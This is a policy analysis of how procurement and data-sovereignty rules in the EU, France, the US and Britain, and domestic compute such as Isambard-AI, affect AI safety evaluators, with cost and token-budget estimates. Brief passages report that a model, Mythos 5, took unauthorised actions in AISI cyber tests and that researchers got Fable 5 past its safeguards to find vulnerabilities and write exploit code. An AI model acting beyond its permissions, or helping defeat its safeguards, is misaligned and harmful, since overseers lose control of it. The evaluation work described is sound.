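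National governments would have to send their assessments to the Commission, which could impose a different level if it found theirs inappropriate. The bill provides no outside check on assessments by the EU's own institutions, so the Commission would decide how sensitive the AI Office's work is, using a method it had written itself.

The assessment could plausibly reach different answers for different work. Running a published mathematics benchmark doesn't obviously protect public order, but level 2 or 3 would be easy to justify for unpublished prompts about biological weapons or working methods for attacking computer networks. In the preamble, the Commission expects that most public services won't need the highest levels. But the assessment applies to activities, so an evaluator that does both kinds of work might have to use two clouds or put everything on the stricter one.

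### The exceptions, and an awkward gap

The bill allows three derogations. A public buyer may choose an unrecognised service if:

- no recognised service can supply what it needs, there is no reasonable alternative, and it hasn't written its specification artificially narrowly;
- it ran a similar tender within the past year and got no suitable bids;
- compliance would mean disproportionate cost.

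Buyers may use these exemptions only in exceptional cases and must justify doing so. None of them mentions research, security testing or AI evaluation, but the first could fit an evaluator well. An evaluator that needs to test a particular frontier model can't substitute another, so naming that model doesn't artificially narrow the contract. The third might help a small institute if the only recognised supplier with enough GPUs charges double, although the article doesn't define "disproportionate".

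Evaluators would need to resolve this before a test. A provider that wants recognition applies to a national authority, which has 60 days to assess the application. Authorities in other countries then have another 60 days to review it. At levels 2 to 4, the provider must also complete an audit before applying. Small and medium-sized providers get automatic recognition at level 1. An evaluator with three weeks to test a model can therefore only use services already on the list or invoke a derogation.

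Read literally, the bill's article on procurement requires the AI Office to use level 1 services but does not require it to buy anything stricter, and the AI Office cannot use the derogations. This may just be bad drafting. The article applies to Union entities, and its paragraph on level 1 names them, but its paragraphs on levels 2 to 4 and on derogations name only "contracting authorities", a term the bill borrows from the directive on national procurement.

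A looser reading, in which the whole article applies to everyone, makes more sense. The preamble mentions "Union and Member States' contracting authorities", and the article on risk assessments requires Union entities to pick a level and, where necessary, migrate. The draft also has other slips, such as the annex citing the wrong article for the approval of foreign countries. Legislators could settle the matter by adding two words to the paragraph on derogations. If they don't, the EU's main evaluation body might have a weaker right to an exception than local contracting authorities, such as town councils.

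The bill would also create a "EuroCloud Federation", in which public bodies share computing they own, free or at cost. The Commission intends such sharing to fall outside procurement rules, which would let an evaluator use another public body's machines without running a tender, if that body had GPUs to spare.

### Whether testing a closed model would be covered

Evaluators access a closed model over a network, on someone else's machines, much as they would a cloud service. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes cloud computing as getting computing resources on demand from a provider over a network, and its description includes ready-made applications such as office software. A paid account for sending prompts to a model could fit that description.

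On the most natural reading, the procurement article doesn't cover pre-deployment tests for which the evaluator gets free access. The article applies to bodies that "procure cloud computing services for their exclusive use", and an evaluator that pays nothing probably isn't procuring. The level 1 paragraph says that public bodies shall "use" recognised services, which sounds broader, but it is part of an article limited to procurement. If the AI Office pays for access, the developer might need recognition at level 1, which a large American company with a European subsidiary could probably obtain. For the higher levels, the evaluator would most likely need a derogation.

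The rules for the evaluator's own cloud could also restrict tests of agents whose models are hosted outside the EU. Suppose the AI Office runs its sandbox on a level 2 service in Europe and tests an agent whose model is on servers in Virginia. The output of each command then goes back to Virginia as part of the next prompt. At levels 1 to 3, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise, which the AI Office could do. But a separate criterion, which applies from level 2 upwards, bars data generated by using the service from leaving the Union "in any case". The output of a command run in a sandbox looks very much like such data.

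A lawyer for the AI Office could reply that the criteria bind the cloud provider, not the evaluator, who sends the output to Virginia. That seems fair, but the annexes call for the provider to give auditors a diagram showing that data does not leave the Union, and a cautious provider might block the traffic to protect its certificate. Extending the customer opt-out that already exists for other data would solve this.

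Even if the procurement article doesn't apply to the model, the rules on the sandbox's cloud might obstruct the test. This would be unintended, since the criterion appears in a clause meant mainly to stop foreign companies from training AI on public-sector data.

### How points for European added value could change a winner

CADA would also require contracting authorities buying "innovative" cloud services or AI systems to award some points for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI industry, for instance by using European hardware, software or research. The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

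That leaves 105 points for everything else, including price and technical performance. Say a foreign bidder scores 92 of those 105 and gets nothing for European added value. A European bidder scores 80 and gets all 15 added-value points:

| Bid | Price and performance (of 105) | European added value (of 15) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| European | 80 | 15 | 95 |

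The European bid wins, although it scores 12 points lower on price and performance. Foreign bidders can also earn points for added value, because the criteria reward European technology and components as well as European companies. If the foreign bid earned 4 points by using some European technology or components, it would reach 96 and win.

The bill requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive", which is hard to reconcile with the example. The phrase presumably means that added value must stay a small part of the total, since there would be no reason to award points that could never change the winner. A losing bidder could well challenge that reading in court.

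An evaluator has some control here because it writes the technical specification. If a test needs a certain number of GPUs with a fast enough connection between them, the evaluator can make that a condition of bidding and reject any bid that doesn't meet it, however many added-value points the bid would earn. The preference would then affect only the choice among suppliers that can do the work. It would do more harm in purchases where quality is a matter of degree, such as a language model for grading answers. The provision requiring these points again mentions only contracting authorities, so on a literal reading it does not cover the AI Office.

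### The Commission's €180 million cloud contract

The European Commission has already tried a version of this in its own buying. In October 2025, it opened a tender for "sovereign" cloud services for the EU institutions. Its *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (2025) describes a plan to choose up to four providers under a new Cloud Sovereignty Framework with eight objectives, including strategic, legal and operational ones.

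The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that the Commission used two sovereignty scores, one of which is the Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL). Webhosting.today's *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means* (2026) describes a scale from SEAL-0, with no sovereignty provisions, to SEAL-4, with an entirely European supply chain from hardware to software. Bids had to reach at least SEAL-2 to be eligible, which made the level a hard threshold, unlike CADA's added-value points. Most winners reached SEAL-3. SEAL-4 also takes hardware into account, unlike CADA's level 4.

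The four winning groups are all European, but one includes S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. The Next Web, in *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), takes this as a sign that foreign technology can count as sovereign if its governance is strict enough. That would help an evaluator that wants a hyperscaler's tools but must also meet a control requirement.

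*Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (European Commission, 2026) states that EU institutions "can procure" services through the contract for up to €180 million over six years, but nothing in the announcement obliges the AI Office to use it. Spread evenly, this is €30 million a year across all institutions, less than half of what Britain spends on AISI alone. The contract could easily pay for the AI Office's sandboxes and storage, but it is not a plan for renting a very large cluster.

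The European Commission's later use of the framework may matter more than the contract. The Commission says it is applying the same criteria to the digital services it provides to its own departments. The AI Office is inside one of those departments, so its internal IT could move to providers with a high sovereignty score well before CADA becomes law. The EU's budget rules already contain a procedure for security-sensitive purchases, which CADA would leave in place. An AI Office contract for testing biological risks might fall under that procedure today if the Commission classed it as sensitive.

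### France's duty to protect sensitive state data

France went further, and did so earlier, with SecNumCloud, a security qualification that its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. Since 2022 the criteria have included protection against non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% individually or 39% together. The qualification therefore depends on who controls the provider as well as on location.

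SecNumCloud qualification is voluntary for providers, but the state must use qualified services for some data. In a circular of May 2023, the prime minister told ministries that commercial cloud services holding particularly sensitive data must have SecNumCloud or an equivalent European qualification and be immune from non-European law. Parliament put the principle into a law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space. The law binds state administrations, many state-funded public agencies, and some public partnerships.

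The law applies only if the data is either a legally protected secret or necessary for an essential state task, and a breach is also likely to harm public order, public safety, health, life or intellectual property. A ministry with a project already under way can get a temporary exception, which must end within 18 months of an acceptable alternative becoming available in France.

France's evaluation institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing state bodies, including ANSSI, and the law still applies to them when they work together. Whether it covers a particular test depends on the data involved. Published test questions would not qualify, but methods for breaking into a power grid almost certainly would, and a developer's confidential documents might, because the law refers to intellectual property.

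S3NS, the company with Google technology in the Commission's contract, also has the French qualification, so a French evaluator can meet the rule for its sandbox and still use software from an American hyperscaler. Meeting the rule is harder when a test sends sensitive prompts to a closed model. The American developer's servers are unlikely to have SecNumCloud, and under the French duty the public body can't simply ask for its data to go elsewhere, as it can under CADA's level 1. The evaluator would probably have to persuade the developer to use a qualified cloud, or show that the prompts don't meet the law's definition of sensitive.

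### America's preference for American AI

The American rule concerns AI products and does not require data to be kept in a particular place. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued it on 3 April 2025 as memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memo is addressed to the heads of executive departments and agencies, so it applies to purchases by CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

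The memo replaced one from the Biden administration and, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, took effect for solicitations after 1 October 2025. The National Law Review reports that it also covers option periods on existing contracts, so an agency can't avoid it by extending an old contract. It doesn't cover ordinary commercial products that contain AI, such as a word processor.

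Summaries differ on how strongly federal guidance favors American AI. *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists a "Buy American" provision among the memo's procurement requirements. The National Law Review expects buying to focus on AI developed and produced in the United States. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reports that a companion memo, M-25-21, only encourages agencies to prioritize American AI. None of them describes a ban on foreign products or a minimum share of American content. The guidance is best read as a preference that agencies have to take seriously but can apply with a lot of discretion. The older Buy American Act adds little, because its restriction on foreign goods has long exempted commercial information technology.

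The preference constrains CAISI little because the strongest closed models and the largest cloud companies are American. The most important foreign models for it to test are Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without issuing a solicitation. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, nine months after the memo took effect, so the memo evidently did not stop that kind of work. Restrictions on particular AI suppliers are separate and can be much stricter.

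In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies share, published a draft clause that would allow contractors to use only American AI systems in the work it covered. If CAISI hired a testing company through one of those contracts, the clause might stop the company from running a Chinese model even to test it, unless an exception for evaluation were added.

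### Britain's spending

British policy on AI sovereignty consists mainly of spending. The government has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies. This may eventually give AISI more domestic suppliers to choose from, but funding a company doesn't oblige any department to buy from it. There is no clear sign that Britain has an equivalent to CADA's minimum level or the French duty.

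General procurement law, by contrast, restricts preferences for British firms. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and buys under the Procurement Act 2023. For contracts above certain values, the Act forbids discrimination against suppliers from countries that have a procurement treaty with Britain, including the United States and the EU's members. A minister who wanted AISI to buy only from British-owned firms would normally need an exemption, most obviously the one for national security. Turobov's reserved share for British firms would face the same restriction.

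AISI therefore seems to be the least constrained of the four evaluation bodies, so it is hard to blame procurement rules for its recent trouble getting access to American models.

### Which measures bind today

The table separates rules that are already binding from preferences, spending and proposals, as of December 2026.

| Measure | Type and status | Who must follow it | Main exceptions | Does it reach the evaluation body? |
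|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | | | | |
| French duty to use SecNumCloud or an equivalent | Location and control requirement, in force | State bodies with particularly sensitive data | Temporary, for projects already under way | Yes for INESIA's members, but only for sensitive tests |
| EU procedure for sensitive purchases | Case-by-case restrictions, in force | EU institutions | Purchases the institution doesn't class as sensitive | Possibly, for some AI Office contracts |
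| **Preferences** | | | | |
| US memo M-25-22 | Preference for American AI, in force | Federal agencies | Ordinary products with embedded AI | Yes for CAISI, with little effect on its choice of test objects |
| **Spending and optional contracts** | | | | |
| Commission's €180 million cloud contract | Available since April 2026 | Nobody has to use it | Not needed | The AI Office may use it |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Funding | No public buyer | Not needed | No duty on AISI |
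| **Proposals** | | | | |
| CADA level 1 | Mostly a location requirement | All public bodies buying cloud services | No suitable service, no suitable bids, or disproportionate cost | Yes for the AI Office, whose right to the exceptions is unclear |
| CADA levels 2 to 4 | Increasingly strict control requirements | Bodies whose work protects public order | As level 1 | Probably for the AI Office's sensitive work |
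| CADA added-value points | Scoring preference, at most 15 of 120 points suggested | Public buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems | Must not be "decisive" | Yes for national evaluators, unclear for the AI Office |
| US draft contract clause | Origin requirement, in the version of March 2026 | Contractors on shared federal contracts | None specific to evaluation | Only through CAISI's contractors |

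## Whether domestic compute and cloud limit what can be measured

No British rule requires AISI to buy domestic computing, and its main research platform runs on Amazon's cloud. AISI also has access to Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, so its case can help us guess what an evaluator would lose if it had to do everything on domestic machines. For closed models, the loss in computing power would probably be small, because the developer's servers do most of the computing. For open-weight models, Isambard-AI is easily big enough. The more likely problems are its software and getting enough capacity at short notice.

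### What AISI runs where

AISI's publications mostly suggest that it runs its evaluations on Amazon Web Services (AWS) rather than on Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a July 2026 AISI post about a security exercise, describes a research platform that runs on AWS. AISI's engineers set the platform up with CDK, Amazon's tool for creating cloud systems through code. AISI could move Inspect and its test tasks to another supplier fairly easily, but it would probably have to rewrite much of the code that creates its servers, networks and permissions.

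The cyber runs behind the July 2026 incident took place in what AISI calls its research environment. AISI doesn't name the cloud in its account of the incident, but the environment is presumably the same platform.

It is less clear where AISI hosts open-weight models. In a job advert, *Software Engineer*, AISI mentions a "model hosting platform" for running frontier open-weight models in evaluations and in studies with human participants, and asks for experience with AWS or another cloud. In a second advert, *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, it asks for AWS as well as Slurm "or similar". Slurm schedules jobs on Isambard-AI and many other supercomputers, so some of AISI's biology and chemistry work may run on a supercomputer. But companies also use Slurm on clusters they rent from cloud providers, so the advert doesn't show which AISI uses.

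The strongest official link between AISI and Isambard-AI is a promise in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT guaranteed AISI a dedicated track on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national pool of public AI computing that includes Isambard-AI, and listed the evaluation of foundation models (large general-purpose models) among the uses. AISI would divide its capacity among projects as it saw fit, but DSIT didn't say how much capacity AISI would get.

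University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project in which Geodesic Research and AISI built open-source language models from scratch to find out whether a model behaves differently if its training data is full of stories about deceptive or dangerous AI. This was alignment research that needed a lot of training compute, not an evaluation of another developer's frontier model.

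AISI therefore almost certainly runs its tests of closed agents from Amazon's cloud, and it has supported training experiments on Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI would also suit the Scale layer of AISI's Engineering Playbook, which is for hosting the largest open-weight models, but AISI doesn't name a machine when it introduces that layer.

### A domestic machine with American chips

According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU, in 1,362 nodes of four chips each. It can do over 21 billion billion low-precision calculations a second (21 exaflops) for AI work. It ranked 11th in the world in November 2025.

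The university runs the machine in Bristol, so it meets a location requirement and very likely a control requirement. It would fail an origin requirement for hardware, because two American companies, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, designed the chips and supplied the system around them, respectively. The network between the nodes is the closest to being British, since the University of Bristol traces some of the network's origins to Gnodal, a Bristol company that the American supercomputer maker Cray bought in 2013.

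The AIRR also includes Dawn, a smaller supercomputer in Cambridge. DSIT plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaflops by 2030, using a mix of supercomputers and rented cloud. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers, describes a cloud contract worth up to £250 million including VAT, lasting up to four years and expected to start in May 2026. The supplier would provide a baseline capacity and extra GPUs on demand, either from its own cloud or by brokering access to several clouds. DSIT wants users to have "timely access to the latest, most advanced hardware".

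The notice gives the UK as the contract's location but doesn't require a British-owned supplier, so an American hyperscaler could provide much of Britain's expanded national resource. DSIT seems comfortable with that. Its roadmap reserves dedicated supercomputers for training models and critical work, and recommends cloud "particularly for inference and more distributed workloads". Inference, which means running a trained model, is most of what an evaluator does.

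### Whether a frontier-sized model fits

An evaluator hosting an open-weight model has to fit the model's weights into GPU memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each therefore needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB), or 1 terabyte. Isambard's user guide to running large models, *Distributed vLLM Inference*, also puts the weights of frontier models at close to 1 terabyte.

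Each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, each with 96 GB of its own memory, for a total of 384 GB. The 1,000 GB model therefore needs at least three nodes. Storing the parameters with fewer bits saves space but can make the model somewhat less accurate.

| Bits per parameter | Weights of a trillion-parameter model | Nodes needed | GPU memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 2 | 268 GB |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 3 | 152 GB |
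| 16 | 2,000 GB | 6 | 304 GB |

The university advertises about 864 GB of unified memory per node, but 480 GB of that is slower memory attached to the ordinary processors. Counting all of it, two nodes would seem to be enough at 8 bits, but a model that spills over into the slower memory runs more slowly.

The leftover memory matters because a model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, and each simultaneous attempt needs its own space for them. With three nodes, each of the 12 GPUs has less than 13 GB left for these results. A tester running dozens of long agent attempts in parallel would want a fourth node, perhaps more.

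Still, three nodes are 0.2% of Isambard-AI. The whole machine could hold 454 copies of the model.

Smaller countries can host such models too. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run a large Chinese open-weight model on Discoverer+, a Bulgarian supercomputer. A server with eight of its Nvidia H200 GPUs, at 141 GB each, has 1,128 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would just fit on one server, which avoids the work of splitting it across several.

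### How much a small computing budget distorts results

The best evidence on this comes from AISI's own researchers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers tested six of them on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps.

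Each model got ten attempts at every task on the five non-cyber benchmarks and five attempts at every task on the cyber ones. The researchers raised the token caps to between 5 and 100 million per attempt. When a model's context filled up, a summary replaced the earlier part so that the model could continue. On the non-cyber benchmarks, the model could resubmit its answer up to 999 times. In five of the ten attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved.

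The table compares scores at the largest budget that other testers typically use with scores at the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
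| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The results behind these averages vary a lot. The FrontierMath gain has a spread of 11 points either way, nearly as large as the gain itself, and the test used only 12 problems.

Computing can also matter on the two software benchmarks despite their small gains, because testers usually allow millions of tokens for them already. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%, which is the more relevant comparison for a body that can't provide the usual number of tokens.

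A low token cap does the most obvious damage on cyber tasks. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached 50 million tokens, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's explanation is that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It also distorts the measured rate of progress, because newer models are better at using a large budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of progress on cyber tasks is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator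 with little compute would therefore also understate to its government how fast models are improving.

The study may overstate the models' performance. It counts an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. That seems fair for hacking, where attackers can see whether they got in, but less fair for a medical question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the solve rates on most benchmarks.

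McFadyen and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a budget was large enough, which is to subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the full cap and divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3). The result estimates how many points a tenfold larger budget would add if the curve kept its current slope, and the researchers treat anything below 1 as nearly flat. If a model scored 38% at 25 million tokens and 41% at 50 million, the result would be about 10 points, and the evaluator would know it had stopped too early. A body limited to a small domestic cluster could publish this number with each result so readers could see how much the cluster was limiting the score.

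But all 12 models in the study are closed, so the tokens came from the developers' servers, and a bigger machine in Bristol would not have produced more of them. For a test like this, the evaluator mainly has to supply the sandboxes, which are mostly ordinary virtual machines without expensive GPUs, and keep them running until the attempts end. The study is very good evidence that evaluators need large computing budgets, but much weaker evidence that they need large domestic clusters, except when they host the model themselves.

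### What a higher price would do

A domestic mandate could still hurt measurement by making computing more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that domestic computing costs 25% more and the evaluator's budget stays the same. The evaluator can then afford 20% fewer runs (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). Statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so it grows by about 12% (1 ÷ √0.8 ≈ 1.12).

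On AISI's 71 cyber tasks, this would mean four attempts at each task instead of five, or 284 runs instead of 355. If the model succeeds half the time and the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error grows from about 5.2 to 5.8 percentage points. That difference seems unlikely to change a minister's decision.

With fewer attempts, evaluators are also more likely to miss tasks that a model can do only some of the time. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds in at least two attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would meet that threshold 47% of the time with five attempts but only 35% with four.

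Alternatively, the evaluator could keep all 355 runs and cut the cap on each from 50 million tokens to 40 million. This is worse in principle, because it lowers every score and more repeats can't correct that, but the loss is modest in practice. AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount, and a 20% cut undoes only about a third of a doubling. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the smaller cap would lower the score by about 1.7 points. AISI's estimate of the length of cyber task that a leading model can complete would drop from 14 hours to about 12, assuming a smooth curve between its two published estimates.

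So the large errors come from budgets that are 10 or 20 times too small, not from an ordinary price premium.

The premium would also apply only to what the evaluator buys domestically. If sandboxes and graders make up a fifth of the cost of testing a closed model, a 25% premium on them raises the total by 5% and cuts the number of runs a fixed budget can pay for by a little under 5%.

Actual costs have been low, at least for AISI. In its work with Irregular, a cyber run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, 355 runs cost $3,550 per model, a tiny share of AISI's £66 million annual budget. But costs are rising quickly. AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions frontier evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens, and a recent model used up to 1 billion on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. At the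 rate of AISI's most expensive run, roughly $1.20 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,200, and 355 of them about $426,000. AISI could afford this for an important model. For the Australian institute, which has A$7.5 million a year, a 25% premium on top of that would be noticeable. An EU body in the same position probably couldn't use CADA's exception for disproportionate cost to avoid a premium that small.

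Better statistics can save more than the premium costs. *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% in every condition AISI tried, with no effect on the scores. AISI tested it on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, and warns that the reduction would be smaller if fewer repeats were planned. The tool drops whole attempts, so it can't help with a low cap on each attempt. Evaluators with cheap foreign computing can use it too, so it makes a premium easier to absorb but doesn't remove the disadvantage.

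### Price, speed and software in practice

The few published comparisons of real prices favour Isambard-AI. The machine's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, told the trade publication TechInformed that its pricing should match or undercut public cloud providers without distorting the market. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* says that Doubleword, a British company, runs models on Isambard-AI at 90–95% lower cost than other leading providers. Both claims come from people involved in running the machine, and the second does not name the providers or models compared. More importantly, taxpayers bought the machine, so these figures are a poor guide to the commercial price an evaluator would have to pay a domestic cloud company in a country without a publicly funded machine.

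Waiting for access could be a bigger problem than the price. In 2025 DSIT described Britain's public research systems as "routinely oversubscribed", though Isambard-AI had not fully opened yet. Since then, the university has aimed to cut the wait from months to days. AISI's dedicated track should let it avoid much of the competition, but an evaluator's demand is very uneven. It may need little compute for a month and then hundreds of GPUs for a week. A cloud with extra capacity on demand suits that pattern much better than a fixed share of a busy machine.

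A rough calculation suggests that AISI wouldn't need a very large share. The Isambard guide reports that a single node processed about 35,800 tokens a second in a speed test of GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. If each of the 355 cyber runs used its full 50 million tokens, the total would be 17.75 billion. One node could process that in just under six days and ten nodes in about 14 hours, using roughly 550 GPU hours either way.

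A trillion-parameter model would be slower. If it needed 20 times as much GPU time, the total would be 11,000 GPU hours, or about two hours on all of Isambard-AI. For comparison, the University of Bristol lists AIRR grants ranging from up to 10,000 GPU hours for first-time users to up to a million for large scientific projects. The speed test used short random prompts, whereas agents keep rereading long histories, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower, but it would have to be very much higher before Isambard-AI was too small.

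Nvidia was already selling a newer generation of chips when Isambard-AI opened, even though the machine went from concept to operation in under two years and similar machines usually take three to five. For open-weight models, older chips mostly make testing slower. The same weights with the same settings should give nearly the same scores on either generation. Scores could differ more if a developer releases a model in a number format that only newer chips handle directly, because converting it may change the model's behaviour slightly.

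Supercomputers lag behind the cloud most clearly in software. The US Department of Energy's *ExaServe Inference Reference Card* (2026) explains that the usual programs for running language models are designed for the cloud. Supercomputers have batch queues, unusual chips and a different way of starting programs, and some problems appear only beyond a hundred nodes. The department is trying to fix this with ExaServe, which turns a reserved block of a supercomputer into a service that answers requests in the same format as OpenAI's. Setup takes one configuration file and one command.

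Isambard-AI's users have had to do more of this work themselves. The guide explains how to set up their own server, with example jobs that reserve the nodes for four hours, and warns that a newly released model may need a nightly pre-release build of the software. In August 2026 the Bristol centre was still preparing a ready-made inference service, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. AISI has engineers who can manage without one, but a small institute might lose a week to setting up its own server.

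Sandboxes may be harder to move than models. Isambard-AI's CPUs use the Arm design, but much of the server software that realistic cyber tests must imitate runs on Intel and AMD processors. Testers could emulate those processors, which is slow, or rebuild the targets for Arm, which risks changing what the tests measure. Keeping the sandboxes on a conventional cloud would be more sensible, and a domestic company could supply one without owning advanced GPUs.

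The claim that domestic computing is good enough therefore holds up well for open-weight models in Britain. Critics are right that it is less convenient, and that it is worse in any country without a machine like Isambard-AI. Tests of open-weight models also tend to have looser deadlines. The evaluator can download the weights and keep them, so a two-week wait for GPUs delays the result but doesn't prevent the test. Deadlines are hard when closed models are tested before release, but most of that computation runs on GPUs that belong to someone else.

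## Whether access to frontier models depends on procurement

The US government twice restricted foreign testers' access to American models in 2026. In June it barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Both restrictions ended within weeks. Purchasing rules played no visible part in either, and it is hard to think of one that would have prevented them. Developers decide who may test a closed model, and the US government can overrule them. A government's purchasing probably influences developers a little, but mainly through how much it buys from them, which has little to do with whether it runs its tests on a domestic cloud.

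### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the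 letter.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests), which it says stops the technique in over 99% of cases.

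On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

### Whether foreign evaluators lost access

AISI had tested both models before their launch. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic names AISI among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

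AISI very probably lost access during the 18 days of the ban. Its British staff are foreign nationals, Anthropic said it was removing access for all users, and neither the company nor the minister mentioned an exception for evaluators. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from America's international partners, so allies were evidently not exempt. However, the minister did not say outright that AISI had lost access. She told the Lords only that the models were unavailable worldwide and that the government was in touch with Washington.

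CAISI, meanwhile, kept working with Fable 5. Anthropic developed the new classifier during the ban, and by 30 June CAISI's researchers had tested both the classifier and the old safeguards. AISI and CAISI both had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and had tested its safeguards side by side for more than a year. The difference in June was that CAISI belonged to the government that had issued the order.

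Anthropic would have had to cut off AISI even if it had run the model in a British data centre, because the order depended on who the users were. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It stresses that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, so a British tester in Anthropic's San Francisco office would also have lost access.

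AISI seems to have been an exception later in the summer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, although Anthropic had otherwise restricted it to selected US organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the AISI cyber tests that went wrong in July.

### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic released the next version of the model, again in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before the release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that comparable American organisations did get access.

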